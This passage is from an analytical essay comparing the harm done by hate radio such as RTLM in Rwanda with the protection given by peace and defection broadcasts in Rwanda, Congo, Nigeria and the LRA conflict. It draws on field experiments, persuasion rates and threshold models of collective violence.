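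Blouin and Mukand found that radio had a greater effect on how people behaved in private than when others were watching. In villages without reception, people offered over 25% more to the other ethnicity in public than in private, although this gap was not significant in every version of the analysis. In villages with reception, they offered about the same either way. People everywhere seemed to know how they were supposed to behave, and those who could hear Radio Rwanda came closer to behaving that way in private.

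However, players in the private game sat face to face, with a member of the research team present. The government had approved the project, and village representatives had supplied the lists from which the researchers drew participants. If Radio Rwanda made people more nervous of informants, they may have trusted the promise of confidentiality less and played more cautiously. Blouin and Mukand acknowledge this possibility, but they found that people with reception were no more inclined to report broken contracts to the authorities or to others in the village.

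Fear explains the memory test less well, because participants had no reason to think it concerned ethnicity and they lost money by getting the answers wrong. The test is the best evidence that people's thinking changed. Yet a person may pay less attention to whether a stranger is Hutu or Tutsi without forgiving anybody. All the strangers in these tests came from other villages. Paluck had asked about a person who had harmed someone from the respondent's own group, and *Musekeweya* made no difference to whether people would share a beer with him. The two results are compatible if radio makes people fairer to strangers but does little for relations with a neighbour who took part in the killing.

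The evidence suggests that people were not just pretending, but "reconciliation" is a generous word for what Blouin and Mukand measured. They do not know whether the change would last through a political transition or even a shift in the president's priorities, and they suspect that this kind of persuasion is easier in a country without free media.

The state's own message also changes during the year. In *Constructing identity through commemoration*, Baldwin describes how the yearly commemoration of the genocide brings open discussion of ethnic identity, through speeches and memorial programming, although the state refuses to recognise ethnicity for the rest of the year. Someone who took the memory test during those months might well sort the photographs differently.

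### The talk show that made listeners less tolerant

Many peace programmes try to get people talking because their makers assume that listeners who discuss a conflict will come to understand the other side. The Rwandan study could not test this assumption, since both groups in the experiment talked the same amount.

Paluck (2010), in *Is it better not to talk?*, tested the idea in another year-long experiment, in eastern DR Congo. A soap opera on conflict and cooperation aired throughout the area. In a random half of the non-overlapping broadcast regions, stations also aired a talk show that urged listeners to discuss these subjects, consider tolerant opinions and imagine how other groups saw things. The talk show used the soap opera to provide what psychologists call extended contact, in which a listener who has no friends in another group hears about someone like himself who does. This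 is supposed to make such friendships seem more normal.

The talk show did get people talking. But compared with people who heard only the soap opera, the talk show's listeners were more intolerant, more mindful of their grievances, and less likely to help community members they disliked.

According to an early summary of the experiment, which the economist Blattman quoted on his blog, discussion had some positive effect on democratic attitudes but also made people more inclined to think violence useful in politics. Paluck measured help by donations of food aid. The early summary describes the decline as one in help across ethnic lines, while the published abstract refers to help for people the listener disliked and does not mention attitudes to political violence. Donors had to give up food, so this is stronger evidence than an answer to an interviewer. This is the only one of these experiments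 in which a programme designed to promote peace made people treat each other worse.

Both halves of the area had the soap opera, so the experiment tested only the talk show and can't show whether the soap opera did any good. If, for example, the soap opera had raised tolerance by five points on some scale and the talk show had then lowered it by three, talk show listeners would be less tolerant than everyone else in the study but still more tolerant than people who had heard neither programme. If the soap opera had no effect, the same three-point drop would leave them less tolerant than if neither programme had aired.

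Nobody has directly compared a soap opera with a talk show. The comparison group for the Rwandan soap opera heard a drama about health, while the one for the Congolese talk show heard a drama about conflict. A short research briefing, *Belief and behaviour change* (2014), can obscure this difference by setting the two programmes side by side, so a reader might conclude that dramas calm people and talk shows inflame them. The briefing also states that changed norms led to changed behaviour in Rwanda, but Paluck could not tell which changed first.

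Blattman asked whether the result would have been the same with a different presenter. Random assignment can't answer this, because every region that got a talk show got the same one. If the host was clumsy or lingered on a subject that made people angry, the experiment would have measured that as an effect of discussion.

There is also some confusion about how strong the design was. 3ie, an organisation that catalogues evaluations of aid, lists Paluck's study as a randomised trial in its map of research on independent media, but as quasi-experimental, with statistical matching, in its map of research on peaceful societies. This may be because chance decided which regions received the show but not who tuned in. As with the Rwandan villages, the number of regions limits the evidence more than the number of people in them does.

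### Why talking might make things worse

The subtitle of Paluck's article mentions group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking to each other. For example, four of five neighbours might resent a group of newcomers. If each neighbour gives one reason for his view, each of the four hears three new arguments for resentment and one against it. They also learn that most of their neighbours agree with them, and anyone who had hidden his resentment out of politeness may start to voice it.

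This is close to the process that Paluck thinks made *Musekeweya* work. Rwandan listeners learned from their neighbours' cheers that others approved of speaking up, while Congolese listeners may have learned that others shared their grievances. If so, whether hearing neighbours makes people more peaceful depends on what those neighbours think. That would give some support to the idea that persuasion protects as well as it harms, although the abstract and the early summary don't report whether perceived norms changed in Congo.

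The two countries also differed in ways that could matter. Rwandans talked about *Musekeweya* ten years after the killing, under a government that punished hostile talk about ethnicity. Congolese listeners lived with continuing violence and, according to the early summary, a "vibrant but contested radio culture". They were probably more likely to voice grievances because theirs were fresh and they had more freedom to speak.

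The subject of a programme may also affect whether discussing it helps. *Entertaining, Informing, Discussing* (Paluck, 2009) describes another experiment, in South Sudan, in which an aid organisation combined radio programmes about democracy with moderated discussion groups. Some episodes covered topics new to most listeners, such as anti-corruption law, while others covered topics on which people probably already had firm views, such as the role of women in politics. Discussion should help more with the new topics, since few people have taken sides on them. In at least one experiment, discussing women's role in politics left people less favourable to including women, so a moderator may not prevent a backlash when the group already has firm views.

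### A drama in the middle of a war

La Benevolencija has made dramas similar to *Musekeweya* for Burundi and eastern DR Congo. In *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?*, Bilali and Vollhardt (2015) tested the Congolese drama on 1,522 people in North and South Kivu and also interviewed focus groups. As in their Rwandan study, they reminded some participants of the drama before asking for their views.

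The reminder made people more likely to think that other groups had suffered as their own had, and less likely to see their own group's suffering as unique. Bilali and Vollhardt had found something similar in Rwanda, so this is one of the few effects that have appeared in two countries with related programmes. But they describe the overall results in Congo as mixed. 3ie's record of their study lists norms about violence and trust among the outcomes, but not violence itself.

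As in Rwanda, the method measures only the effect of a reminder. But if a reminder has mixed effects, a drama that suited Rwanda in peacetime may not work as well among people who are still being attacked.

A newer experiment, which did not use radio, supports the idea of appealing to shared suffering. *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* tested a speech by a Western politician on Americans in December 2023, when anger over the war was intense. Muslims and Jews who received the speech felt warmer towards the other side, by similar amounts, and part of the effect remained after three days. That is a short follow-up, though longer than in most studies of this kind. The participants also lived in the United States, where warmer feelings carried little of the risk they might carry in Kivu or Gaza.

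*Musekeweya* relies on a story about somebody else's conflict, and the effect of such stories is less certain. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* describes a more direct version, in which people in the Israeli–Palestinian setting learned about a different conflict and the peace process that followed. Support for conciliatory policies rose in some cases and not in others. The researchers thought people might need to hear from a member of their own group that the comparison applied, so they designed another experiment with such a speaker.

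### Calling Rwandan fighters home from Congo

The United Nations mission in Congo also used radio to urge Hutu fighters from Rwanda who had stayed there after the genocide to disarm and return home. Its programme was called *Gutahuka*, roughly "going home" in Kinyarwanda. It is the closest parallel to the messages for the LRA, so a careful study of it would be the most useful test of whether those results recur.

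Apparently nobody has done such a study. Counting the fighters who went home would not be enough, because some would have left anyway under military pressure or to rejoin their families. Fear of returning was also a bigger obstacle for *Gutahuka* than for the Ugandan stations. Some of the men in Congo had reason to fear prosecution for genocide, while many LRA fighters had been abducted from families who wanted them back, so a programme that worked on one group could have failed on the other.

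### Persuading people to take fighters back

A fighter who answers such an appeal needs somewhere to go. In Maiduguri, the Nigerian city where the jihadist group Boko Haram began, 40% of people in one survey would not accept a former fighter in their community. Blair, Littman and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict*, tried to change their minds with a radio message from a well-known Muslim cleric. He explained what religious texts teach about forgiveness, announced that he forgave repentant fighters and called on his followers to do the same.

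Between August and October 2018 the researchers interviewed 1,452 Muslim adults in 67 neighbourhoods and camps for displaced people. Two thirds had lost a relative to Boko Haram, and about a quarter had seen the group kill someone. The researchers randomly assigned 699 participants to hear the cleric and 753 to hear a programme about clean water and hygiene. Each participant invited a few relatives or neighbours to listen too, since people there usually listen to the radio together. The guests then left, and the interviewer described a young man called Ali or Usman who had fought for Boko Haram and now wanted to come back.

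| Outcome | Hygiene programme | Effect of the cleric's message |
|---|---|---|
| He should be allowed to stay | 60% | +10 points |
| Willingness to deal with him (average of six questions) | 53% | +9 points |
| Neighbours and local leaders would accept him (average of three questions) | 56% | +7 points |
| Anger at what he did | 36% | −2 points (not significant) |
| Fear of what he might do | 53% | No change |

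The six questions about dealing with the man ranged from trading with him to letting one's child marry him, and answers to each shifted by 8 to 10 points. The effect was similar regardless of his age or how long he had spent with the group.

This doesn't fit the pattern in Rwanda very well. In Maiduguri, people's own views changed at least as much as their beliefs about what their neighbours thought. This may be because the broadcasts dealt with different kinds of opinion. *Musekeweya* tried to teach a theory of how violence develops, which clashed with what listeners remembered of 1994. The cleric asked people who already trusted him to make a decision about one man, and gave them a religious reason for it. Perhaps radio changes people's judgements about what to do, and their beliefs about their neighbours' judgements, more easily than it changes their explanations of what happened.

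The experiment by Blair and colleagues does not show that the speaker's authority mattered, although they credit trusted authorities. The hygiene programme used for comparison differed in subject as well as speaker. A shopkeeper making the same case for forgiveness might have done nearly as well, but testing that would have required a third group. The researchers concede that they can't separate the effect of the religious content from that of the religious leader. They also mention an experiment by Grossman, Nomikos and Siddiqui in which messages from religious leaders failed to change attitudes to violent extremism among adolescents in Burkina Faso.

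Some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted. Blair and colleagues reply that such people would also have claimed to feel less anger and fear. This is reasonable up to a point, but a polite person can say he accepts a former fighter and still admit being afraid of him.

The interviewers questioned participants within minutes of the broadcast and, for the participants' safety, did not return. Nobody observed how a real returnee fared. Even if every answer was sincere, about three people in ten still wanted the man kept out after hearing the cleric, and even a few of them could make a village dangerous for him. Blair and colleagues think the effect of a single message may well wear off and that repeated messages, on air or in the mosque, would have a better chance of producing a lasting one.

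Another Nigerian trial, *Countering Violent Extremism in Nigeria*, tested a series rather than a single message and had weaker results. Researchers recruited 2,064 people by text message and assigned them to listen each week for two months to either a show called *Ina Mafita* or professional football matches. The show strengthened listeners' belief that being a role model is important. It also seemed to increase their belief in the value of local committees that reintegrate young people at risk, but the change was not statistically significant.

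The effects were larger among people who followed instructions closely and among those who liked the story. This is weak evidence that more listening would have produced more change, because people who stick with a programme for two months and enjoy it were probably more open to its message from the start. The trial has one advantage over the experiments with listening groups, which is that people listened under more ordinary conditions, with nobody sitting with them, bringing drinks or watching their faces. Radio changed one belief under these conditions, but its effect on the other is uncertain.

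### Where the effects appear

Paluck's finding that perceived norms can change has held up reasonably well. They changed in Rwanda and again in Maiduguri. In a related field, Green and colleagues found that a media campaign shifted norms about reporting violence against women in the home. Paluck's finding that most beliefs do not change has not held up well, at least if beliefs include attitudes to other people. State radio made Rwandans more trusting of the other group, the cleric made people in Maiduguri more accepting, and the Congolese talk show made its audience less tolerant.

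There is much less evidence on behaviour. Outside the LRA study, it consists of a discussion about a stereo, offers of up to a day's wage, a choice of partners for a task and donations of food. These were real decisions, but none put anyone in danger. Refusing a militia's orders is much harder than sharing 600 francs with a stranger, and no experiment has tested whether people who do one would also do the other.

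| Outcome | Change towards peace | No clear change | Change away from peace | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal beliefs and attitudes | Radio Rwanda (trust, less attention to ethnicity); Congolese drama (shared suffering); Nigerian cleric (accepting a fighter); *Ina Mafita* (role models) | *Musekeweya* (most beliefs); Nigerian cleric (anger, fear); *Ina Mafita* (local committees) | Congolese talk show (intolerance, grievances) | LRA messages |
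| Perceived norms | *Musekeweya* (dissent, marriage); Nigerian cleric (whether others would accept a fighter) | *Musekeweya* (mistrust in the community) | None found | Radio Rwanda; LRA messages |
| Behaviour | *Musekeweya* (dissent and cooperation in groups); Radio Rwanda (private offers, choice of partners); LRA messages (returns) | Radio Rwanda (public offers) | Congolese talk show (less help for disliked people); LRA messages (more looting) | Nigerian cleric |
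| Violence | LRA messages (fewer deaths, attacks and clashes) | LRA messages (total abductions) | LRA messages (slightly more raids with injuries or abductions) | *Musekeweya*; Radio Rwanda; Congolese talk show and drama; both Nigerian programmes |

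## Comparing the size of the harm with the size of the protection

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM drew about 51,000 people into the violence of the Rwandan genocide. The corresponding estimate for the LRA is that radio brought 297 people out of the group. Much of the gap comes from the difference in size between the two conflicts. As a share of everyone who took part in the genocide or went home from the LRA, the two effects are close, and the protective one is slightly larger.

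### How much of the genocide RTLM caused

Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison of villages with and without a clear RTLM signal relies on prosecutions in the gacaca courts. The courts accused about 77,000 people of organised attacks, which at village level usually meant belonging to a militia, and about 433,000 of committing violence as individuals.

By his estimate, full reception raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62–69% compared with no reception. The effect on the whole country was much smaller because the signal was patchy. According to Danning, the median village had only 10% coverage, and only 104 of the 1,065 villages in the data had 50% or more.

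Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception. When the share of people within 10 km who could receive RTLM was one standard deviation higher (18 percentage points), a village had about 48% more militia prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such effect from reception in villages further away, and no effect of nearby reception on individual violence. Interviews with killers suggest how militia violence spread. One recalled Interahamwe reinforcements arriving in vehicles from the surrounding areas to lead the bigger operations.

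To get a national total, Yanagizawa-Drott used these estimates to predict how many people in each village would have been prosecuted without RTLM. He repeated the calculation 500 times, varying the estimates within their margins of error, and averaged the results.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individual | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
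| Total (rounded separately) | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

About 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members joined because of radio reception in neighbouring villages, and 6,000 because of reception in their own. The estimate for individual violence, which accounts for more than half of the total, is significant only at the 10% level.

Two checks support the finding. Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect, so a radio signal alone did not increase violence. Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999–2000 in case the court records were misleading. Where RTLM's signal was good, mothers had lost more children, mainly sons, but only if the family had lived in the village during the genocide. His estimate of RTLM's effect has also changed little since his 2009 draft, which attributed about 9% of the genocide to the station. By contrast, the estimate of deaths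 prevented in the LRA conflict halved between draft and publication.

Danning doubts the estimate because being able to receive the broadcasts is a poor measure of who listened. He also cites an earlier analysis by Nyseth Nzitatira, then publishing as Nyseth Brehm, who examined the same data by commune and found no significant link between coverage and the level of killing. But Yanagizawa-Drott relied on differences between neighbouring villages, which are lost when whole communes are compared, so her result casts doubt on his estimate but does not refute it.

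The perpetrators' own accounts roughly match the estimate of a tenth. When Straus asked convicted perpetrators whether the radio had led them to take part in attacks, 15% of the 176 who answered said yes. But the question covered every station, and a prisoner might blame the radio to look less guilty.

### Four ways to compare the effects

The table compares the number of people who joined the genocide because of RTLM with the number who left the LRA because of radio. The LRA figures are those published in the American Economic Association's summary. The last three rows are rough calculations that appear in neither study and rest on assumptions explained below.

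| Yardstick | RTLM | Messages to the LRA | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 51,000 | 297 | RTLM, about 170 times |
| Share of all who took part or returned | 9.9% | 14% | LRA messages, slightly |
| Per 1,000 people within reach | 35 | 100 | LRA messages, about 3 times |
| Per 1,000 people within reach who were likely to take part or return | 175 | 100 | RTLM, nearly twice |
| Per hour of broadcasting | 42 | 0.008 | RTLM, about 5,000 times |

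The gap in absolute numbers is smaller for deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000, a figure Yanagizawa-Drott himself calls speculative. That is 43 times the 1,151 deaths that radio prevented in the LRA conflict. But the messages to the LRA had far fewer deaths to prevent. According to the 2018 draft by Armand and colleagues, LRA violence killed 3,137 people between 2008 and 2015. Adding the 1,151 prevented deaths gives about 4,300, so even a broadcast that stopped every killing would have saved fewer than a tenth as many people as RTLM may have killed.

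Comparing shares adjusts for this difference in scale. Radio accounted for 297 of the 2,073 returnees, or 14%, and RTLM for about 10% of the people prosecuted. The difference means little because both estimates are uncertain. In the draft, the standard deviation of the number of returnees due to radio was 273. If the published estimate is about as uncertain, one standard deviation either way gives a range of 1% to 27% of returnees.

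The protection exceeds the harm more clearly when both are measured as shares of deaths. If about 4,300 people would have died without the messages to the Lord's Resistance Army, the messages prevented 27% of those deaths, while RTLM caused perhaps 10% of deaths in the Rwandan genocide. Percentages also make reductions look smaller than equivalent increases, because deaths that fell by 27% would have to rise by 37% to return to their original level.

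To compare the effects per person within reach, we need the size of each audience. Rwanda had 1,513 villages, and those in Yanagizawa-Drott's data averaged 4,850 people, which suggests a population of about 7.3 million. Danning calculates from the same data that 19.8% of people, or about 1.45 million, had reception. For every 1,000 people with reception, RTLM drew about 35 people into the violence, although some of those 35 lived in nearby villages.

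Nobody knows how many people spent time with the LRA between 2008 and 2015. A total of 3,000 would cover the 2,073 who returned, the few hundred who stayed, and others who died or were captured by soldiers. If the total was 3,000, radio brought home about 100 of every 1,000 people. If it was 5,000, the rate would be about 60 per 1,000, which is still higher than RTLM's 35.

This comparison counts all Rwandans within RTLM's range, including infants, grandmothers and Tutsi, as possible recruits to the genocide, whereas the LRA messages were meant for almost everyone in the LRA. If one in five people within RTLM's range was a Hutu man old enough to take part, RTLM drew in about 175 people per 1,000 such men, more than the LRA messages brought home. The ranking therefore depends on whom one counts as the audience, even before considering how many of them listened.

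The gap is widest when measured per hour of broadcasting. If RTLM broadcast for 12 hours a day during the 100 days of the genocide, it was on the air for 1,200 hours and drew in about 42 people per hour. Nineteen stations broadcast messages to the LRA, each averaging about 80 minutes a day. If each did so for four years, they aired about 37,000 hours of messages, or 125 hours for every return. Even if RTLM had broadcast 24 hours a day for its whole year on the air, it would have drawn in about 700 times as many people per hour as the LRA messages brought back.

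But an hour of RTLM reached more than a million people, while an hour of messages in the bush may have reached a few dozen fighters. Persuasion depends on how much each listener could hear. Returnees in the researchers' survey had spent an average of 27 months with the LRA. A fighter who stayed within range of one typical station throughout could have heard about 1,100 hours of messages, close to the 1,200 hours of RTLM. The huge gap per hour therefore comes mostly from the number of people listening. A mass audience in one small country is easier to reach than scattered bands across an area more than ten times as large.

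The effects also built up unevenly, which an average per hour doesn't show. Less than an hour of messages a day had little effect on the LRA. In Rwanda, militia violence rose sharply only where RTLM covered a large part of a village, although the estimates at each level of coverage were imprecise. Both studies suggest that a broadcast can have little effect until it reaches enough people, or reaches them often enough, so half as much broadcasting might have had much less than half the effect.

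Comparing the percentage effects in the two studies is misleading. Full reception of RTLM raised prosecutions by 62–69%, while more than an hour of daily messages across a whole square reduced the LRA study's measure of deaths by 14.7%, so the harm looks four times as strong as the protection. But both studies added one to each count before taking logarithms, which distorts the LRA figure far more because its counts are much smaller. An average Rwandan village had more than 300 people prosecuted, whereas an average square in the LRA study had about one death every 20 years.

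### The persuasion rate

Economists have a standard way to compare messages with different audiences. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use it to put studies of voters, consumers and donors on a single scale. The persuasion rate is the share of people reached by a message, and not already acting as it urges, who change what they do because of it:

*f* = 100 × (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / (*e*ₜ − *e*꜀) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

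Here *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the shares of the treatment and comparison groups that act as the message urges, and *e*ₜ and *e*꜀ are the shares that receive it. The share that would act without any message is *y*₀. Dividing by the difference in exposure accounts for people in the treatment group who never heard the message. Dividing by 1 − *y*₀ leaves out people who would have acted anyway.

The experiment in Maiduguri is a simple example, although it measured what people said about a former fighter, not what they did. Without the cleric's message, 60% of participants said they would let the man stay, compared with about 70% who heard it. Everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group heard the message, so the difference in exposure is 1. The persuasion rate is (0.10 / 1) × (1 / 0.40), or 25%, meaning that one in four people who would otherwise have turned the man away changed their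 minds. If only half of the treatment group had heard the message, the same difference in answers would give a persuasion rate of 50%.

None of the main radio studies supplies everything needed to calculate a persuasion rate for violence.

| What the formula needs | RTLM | Messages to the LRA | *Musekeweya* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference in violence, or in leaving an armed group | Yes, prosecutions | Yes, returns and deaths | No |
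| The number of people who could have acted | Only village populations | No | Yes |
| The share who heard the broadcasts | No | Only among returnees | Yes, about 36 in 40 at a typical session |
| The share who would have acted anyway | Only with a guess at the number of potential killers | Only with a guess at the number of members | Not for violence |

Neither study of violence recorded who listened. In the Rwandan communes studied, 34% of households owned a radio, but many other people listened too. Of the LRA returnees surveyed, 95.5% had heard the messages directly or through others, but the fighters who stayed may have heard fewer messages or believed them less.

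The same guesses as before give rough persuasion rates. About 290,000 Hutu men would have been within RTLM's range, and around 200,000 of them would not have taken part without it. Reception in their own villages led some 34,000 people to take part. If all the men listened, the persuasion rate was about 17%, and if half did, it was about 34%. For the LRA, some 1,776 people would have returned without the messages, and radio persuaded another 297. If 3,000 people passed through the group and all heard the messages, radio persuaded 24% of the 1,224 who would not otherwise have returned. With 5,000 people in the group, the rate drops to 9%.

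These ranges overlap, so they don't show that either kind of broadcast was more persuasive, and they are too wide to show that the two were equally persuasive. Better data would not solve every problem. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the true rate as the share of people who act with the message among those who would not act without it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates it. A single rate also hides backlash. If a broadcast persuades ten people to act and puts off five who would otherwise have acted, the formula counts only the net gain of five.

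### Prosecutions, deaths and time

An extra person prosecuted for genocide does not necessarily mean an extra death. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a study by Straus in which the average group of attackers had 116 members. A 117th man may have killed someone who would otherwise have lived, or he may have made no difference to the death toll. If many of the people RTLM drew in joined large groups, the station caused fewer than 50,000 deaths.

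Accounting for the militias' role in the killing raises the estimate. Militias made up about 15% of the people prosecuted but probably did most of the killing, and RTLM had its largest effect on them. If militias were responsible for half of the deaths and individuals for the other half, RTLM's share would be the average of 29% for militias and 6.5% for individuals, or nearly 18%. With 500,000 deaths in total, that is almost 90,000 people.

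Leaving the LRA was also a different kind of act from joining the violence in Rwanda. A Rwandan villager could join an attack and go home the same day, whereas an LRA fighter who left was usually giving up his whole way of life and risking death on the way out. Persuading one fighter to leave may therefore take more than persuading one villager to join a crowd. But many people in the LRA already wanted to go home, while few Rwandans can have wanted to kill their neighbours before the war.

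The time scales differ even more. RTLM's estimated effect was roughly 500 deaths a day for about 100 days. Radio prevented 1,151 deaths in the LRA conflict over eight years, or about one every two and a half days. Broadcasts meant to reduce violence have far less time to work during a genocide than during a slow insurgency.

In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning distinguishes RTLM broadcasts that told killers where to find victims from those that might have made ordinary people hate. Both kinds could raise the number of prosecutions, and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate cannot separate their effects. The LRA messages raise the same problem, since they told fighters where to surrender as well as why they should. Comparing the two totals therefore compares the combined effects of persuasion and directions, not persuasion alone.

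Both totals also rest on the assumption that everything except the broadcasts would have stayed the same. Without RTLM, Hutu hard-liners might have used Radio Rwanda for the same purpose or sent more recruiters into the villages. Without its radio stations, the campaign against the LRA might have dropped more leaflets. If either group would have found a substitute, its broadcasts made less difference than estimated.

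*Musekeweya* cannot be included in the comparison because nobody has evidence for how many lives a change in norms saves. An estimate based on assuming, for example, that a village where more people speak up is 5% less likely to join a massacre would only repeat that assumption.

### Violence that never happened

Researchers study RTLM because so many people died. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a count of nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945, and he estimates radio's contribution to one of them, a case with a notorious radio station. Hate stations that started no violence attract much less attention. RTLM is therefore one of the deadliest cases of hate radio, and judging all hate radio by it would overstate the usual harm.

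Some research on other cases is less alarming. Danning describes a study by Adena and colleagues in which Nazi radio increased hostile acts against Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism but reduced them where anti-Semitism had been weak. He also cites Warren's finding that African countries with more radios had less collective violence. This is only a correlation, so countries with more radios may be more peaceful for other reasons. But if ordinary broadcasting does make countries more peaceful, most of its benefit has gone unnoticed.

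Prevented violence is hard to detect, even when researchers look for it. If ten tense districts each had a 10% chance of a massacre that would kill 1,000 people, a peace programme that halved the chance would save 500 lives on average. But the chance of no massacre in any of the ten districts would be 35% without the programme and 60% with it. If the districts stayed calm, nobody could tell whether the programme had helped. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need more than 400 districts with the programme and as many without it.

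The woman in Burundi who thanked Bushnell because nobody had been killed that night was judging from one district and one night. Rwanda has had no second genocide since *Musekeweya* began, but its strong state, large army and strict controls on speech could also explain that, so it is unclear how much violence, if any, the soap opera prevented.

Armand and colleagues could measure lives saved because the LRA was already killing people often enough for a fall in deaths to show up in the data. Their study is therefore about ending violence that has already begun. Programmes that prevent violence from starting could save more lives, but their successes would rarely show up in a study like this one.

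Selection can also make protective broadcasts look more effective than they are. "Come home" radio had a reputation for success in Uganda before anyone measured its effect further north, and its supporters and funders wanted to know whether it worked. A station that broadcast appeals to a rebel group for a few months and got no response would probably have left no database. Without studies of such failures, nobody can say whether the LRA result is typical.

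### What the numbers mean for the four views

Radio can be worth jamming or funding even when it plays a minor part in a conflict. About nine in ten of the people prosecuted in Rwanda, and six in seven of the people who left the LRA, would have acted as they did without the broadcasts. These figures give some support to the view that radio does little either way, and Straus could accept both and still argue that recruitment in person mattered more. But a tenth of half a million people is a catastrophe, and preventing about a quarter of the deaths in a war is hard to call a marginal effect.

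The absolute totals differ mostly because the Rwandan genocide was far larger than the LRA's violence after 2008, so they are weak evidence that persuasion harms more than it protects. A protective broadcast that prevented a tenth of the killing in Rwanda would have saved about 50,000 people. Incitement does have one advantage, which is arithmetic rather than psychological. A peace station can prevent only the deaths that would otherwise happen, so in a country at peace it may have almost none to prevent, while a hate station could still cause many.

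The case that persuasion protects as well as it harms is stronger than the totals suggest. The shares are close, the rough persuasion rates overlap, and the ranking changes with the definition of the audience. These estimates give good reason to doubt that harmful persuasion is a hundred times as strong as protective persuasion, but they are too uncertain to rule out that it is two or three times as strong.

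If a broadcast's effect depends mainly on circumstances, the ratio of harm to protection should vary from one conflict to the next, but two broadcasts are too few to show whether it does. Similar shares could mean that persuasion works about equally well in both directions, or that each station happened to get about as much help from its circumstances as it needed.

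## What each kind of message needs in order to work

RTLM and the stations that appealed to the LRA both had powerful backers. Protecting people through persuasion will generally be harder than harming them if peacemakers have less of this backing, or have to persuade more people or less willing ones.

### How many people have to move

Few people attack their neighbours alone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before he does. The threshold reflects everything he expects to gain or lose. A man who has little to fear from arrest has a low one, and a man with a threshold of 0 will start without company. If *n*(*t*) people have joined by round *t*, and *F*(*n*) is the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower, then

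*n*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*n*(*t*))

The attack stops growing when *n* no longer changes.

Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100, but ten people are enough to show how it works. Suppose ten men have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first sets off towards a Tutsi family's house. The man with a threshold of 1 follows him, the man with a threshold of 2 follows them both, and eventually all ten have joined. Now suppose the second man wants to see two others go before he does. Nobody follows the first man, so he attacks alone.

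| Change to the group | Thresholds | How many join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The second man waits for two others instead of one | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The instigator waits for one other | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| The last man refuses outright | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
| A different group, with two instigators and readier followers | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10 |
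| The same group, after one instigator decides to wait for one other | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10 |

The change in the second row also works in reverse. If a hate broadcaster persuades one of the men who wait for two others to wait for only one, all ten join. A push of the same size can therefore stop an attack or start it, as symmetry predicts. Protection even has a slight advantage in this example. Making a randomly chosen man in the first group wait for one more person would cut the attack from ten men to an average of 4.5, because he and everyone who would have joined after him would stay out. In the stalled group, only two of the ten men could restart the attack by waiting for one person fewer.

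That advantage disappears in the group with two instigators, because either could bring out the rest and a peacemaker would have to hold back both. Rwanda in 1994 was probably closer to this case, since the militias supplied men who were ready to go first. This supports the view that harmful messages have the advantage, but only where somebody has already organised more attackers than an attack needs.

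The example also shows why a large effect does not prove strong persuasion. Granovetter warned that two crowds of almost identical people can behave completely differently, so we cannot safely infer what people wanted from what the crowd did. RTLM may have persuaded relatively few people directly, and many others may have followed them.

People who protect others may have thresholds too. Granovetter suggested applying the model to bystanders deciding whether to step in. A villager might object to an attack only after two neighbours have objected, and a drama in which characters defy their leaders could encourage someone to object first. But in April 1994 opposition was harder to start than killing, because the authorities approved of the attacks and had made it life-threatening to be the first to oppose one.

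Leaving an armed group is different because one person can do it alone. If a message persuades three of ten fighters to go home, three leave, though the other seven may stay. The broadcaster doesn't have to persuade a particular person the others depend on. This fits the finding that the messages to the LRA increased departures of one or two people rather than larger groups.

Still, a fighter's decision to leave can depend on whether others have left. Granovetter's examples include people who sit through a boring lecture because nobody else has walked out. An LRA fighter who is afraid to leave first may go after hearing on the radio that three former comrades got home safely. He would leave alone, perhaps months after them, so Armand and colleagues would not have counted them as a group. Safe returns may therefore make later "come home" messages more persuasive, but this effect would build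 much more slowly than a mob grows.

### Captives, volunteers and believers

The LRA abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people for at least a day between 1995 and 2004, according to research that Armand and colleagues cite. Most were adolescents, whom the group considered easier to indoctrinate. Abductees often already want to go home before they hear a message urging them to. The LRA result is therefore good evidence that radio can help captives leave, but weaker evidence that it can persuade people who have chosen to fight.

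But not everyone in the LRA was simply a captive. Its early members saw themselves as defending the Acholi, their people in northern Uganda, and in later years many fighters stayed because of the status they had gained. A boy abducted at 12 might command men at 25 but have little standing in his home village. Even if his mother promised to welcome him, he would lose his rank by returning.

Colombia provides better evidence on volunteers. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) studied 582 people who had joined left-wing guerrilla groups, mainly the FARC. Of these, 506 had surrendered individually, 27 had joined right-wing paramilitaries, and 49 had been captured by the army. The researchers could not survey guerrillas who were still fighting, so they used the captured ones to represent those who had stayed.

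About 14% of the 582 said they had joined mainly because they believed in the group's ideology, and 17% because they needed money or work. The believers were almost 85% less likely than other recruits to have switched sides rather than been captured. People who had joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely as others to have done so. Neither motive made a statistically significant difference to whether people gave up the war and went home.

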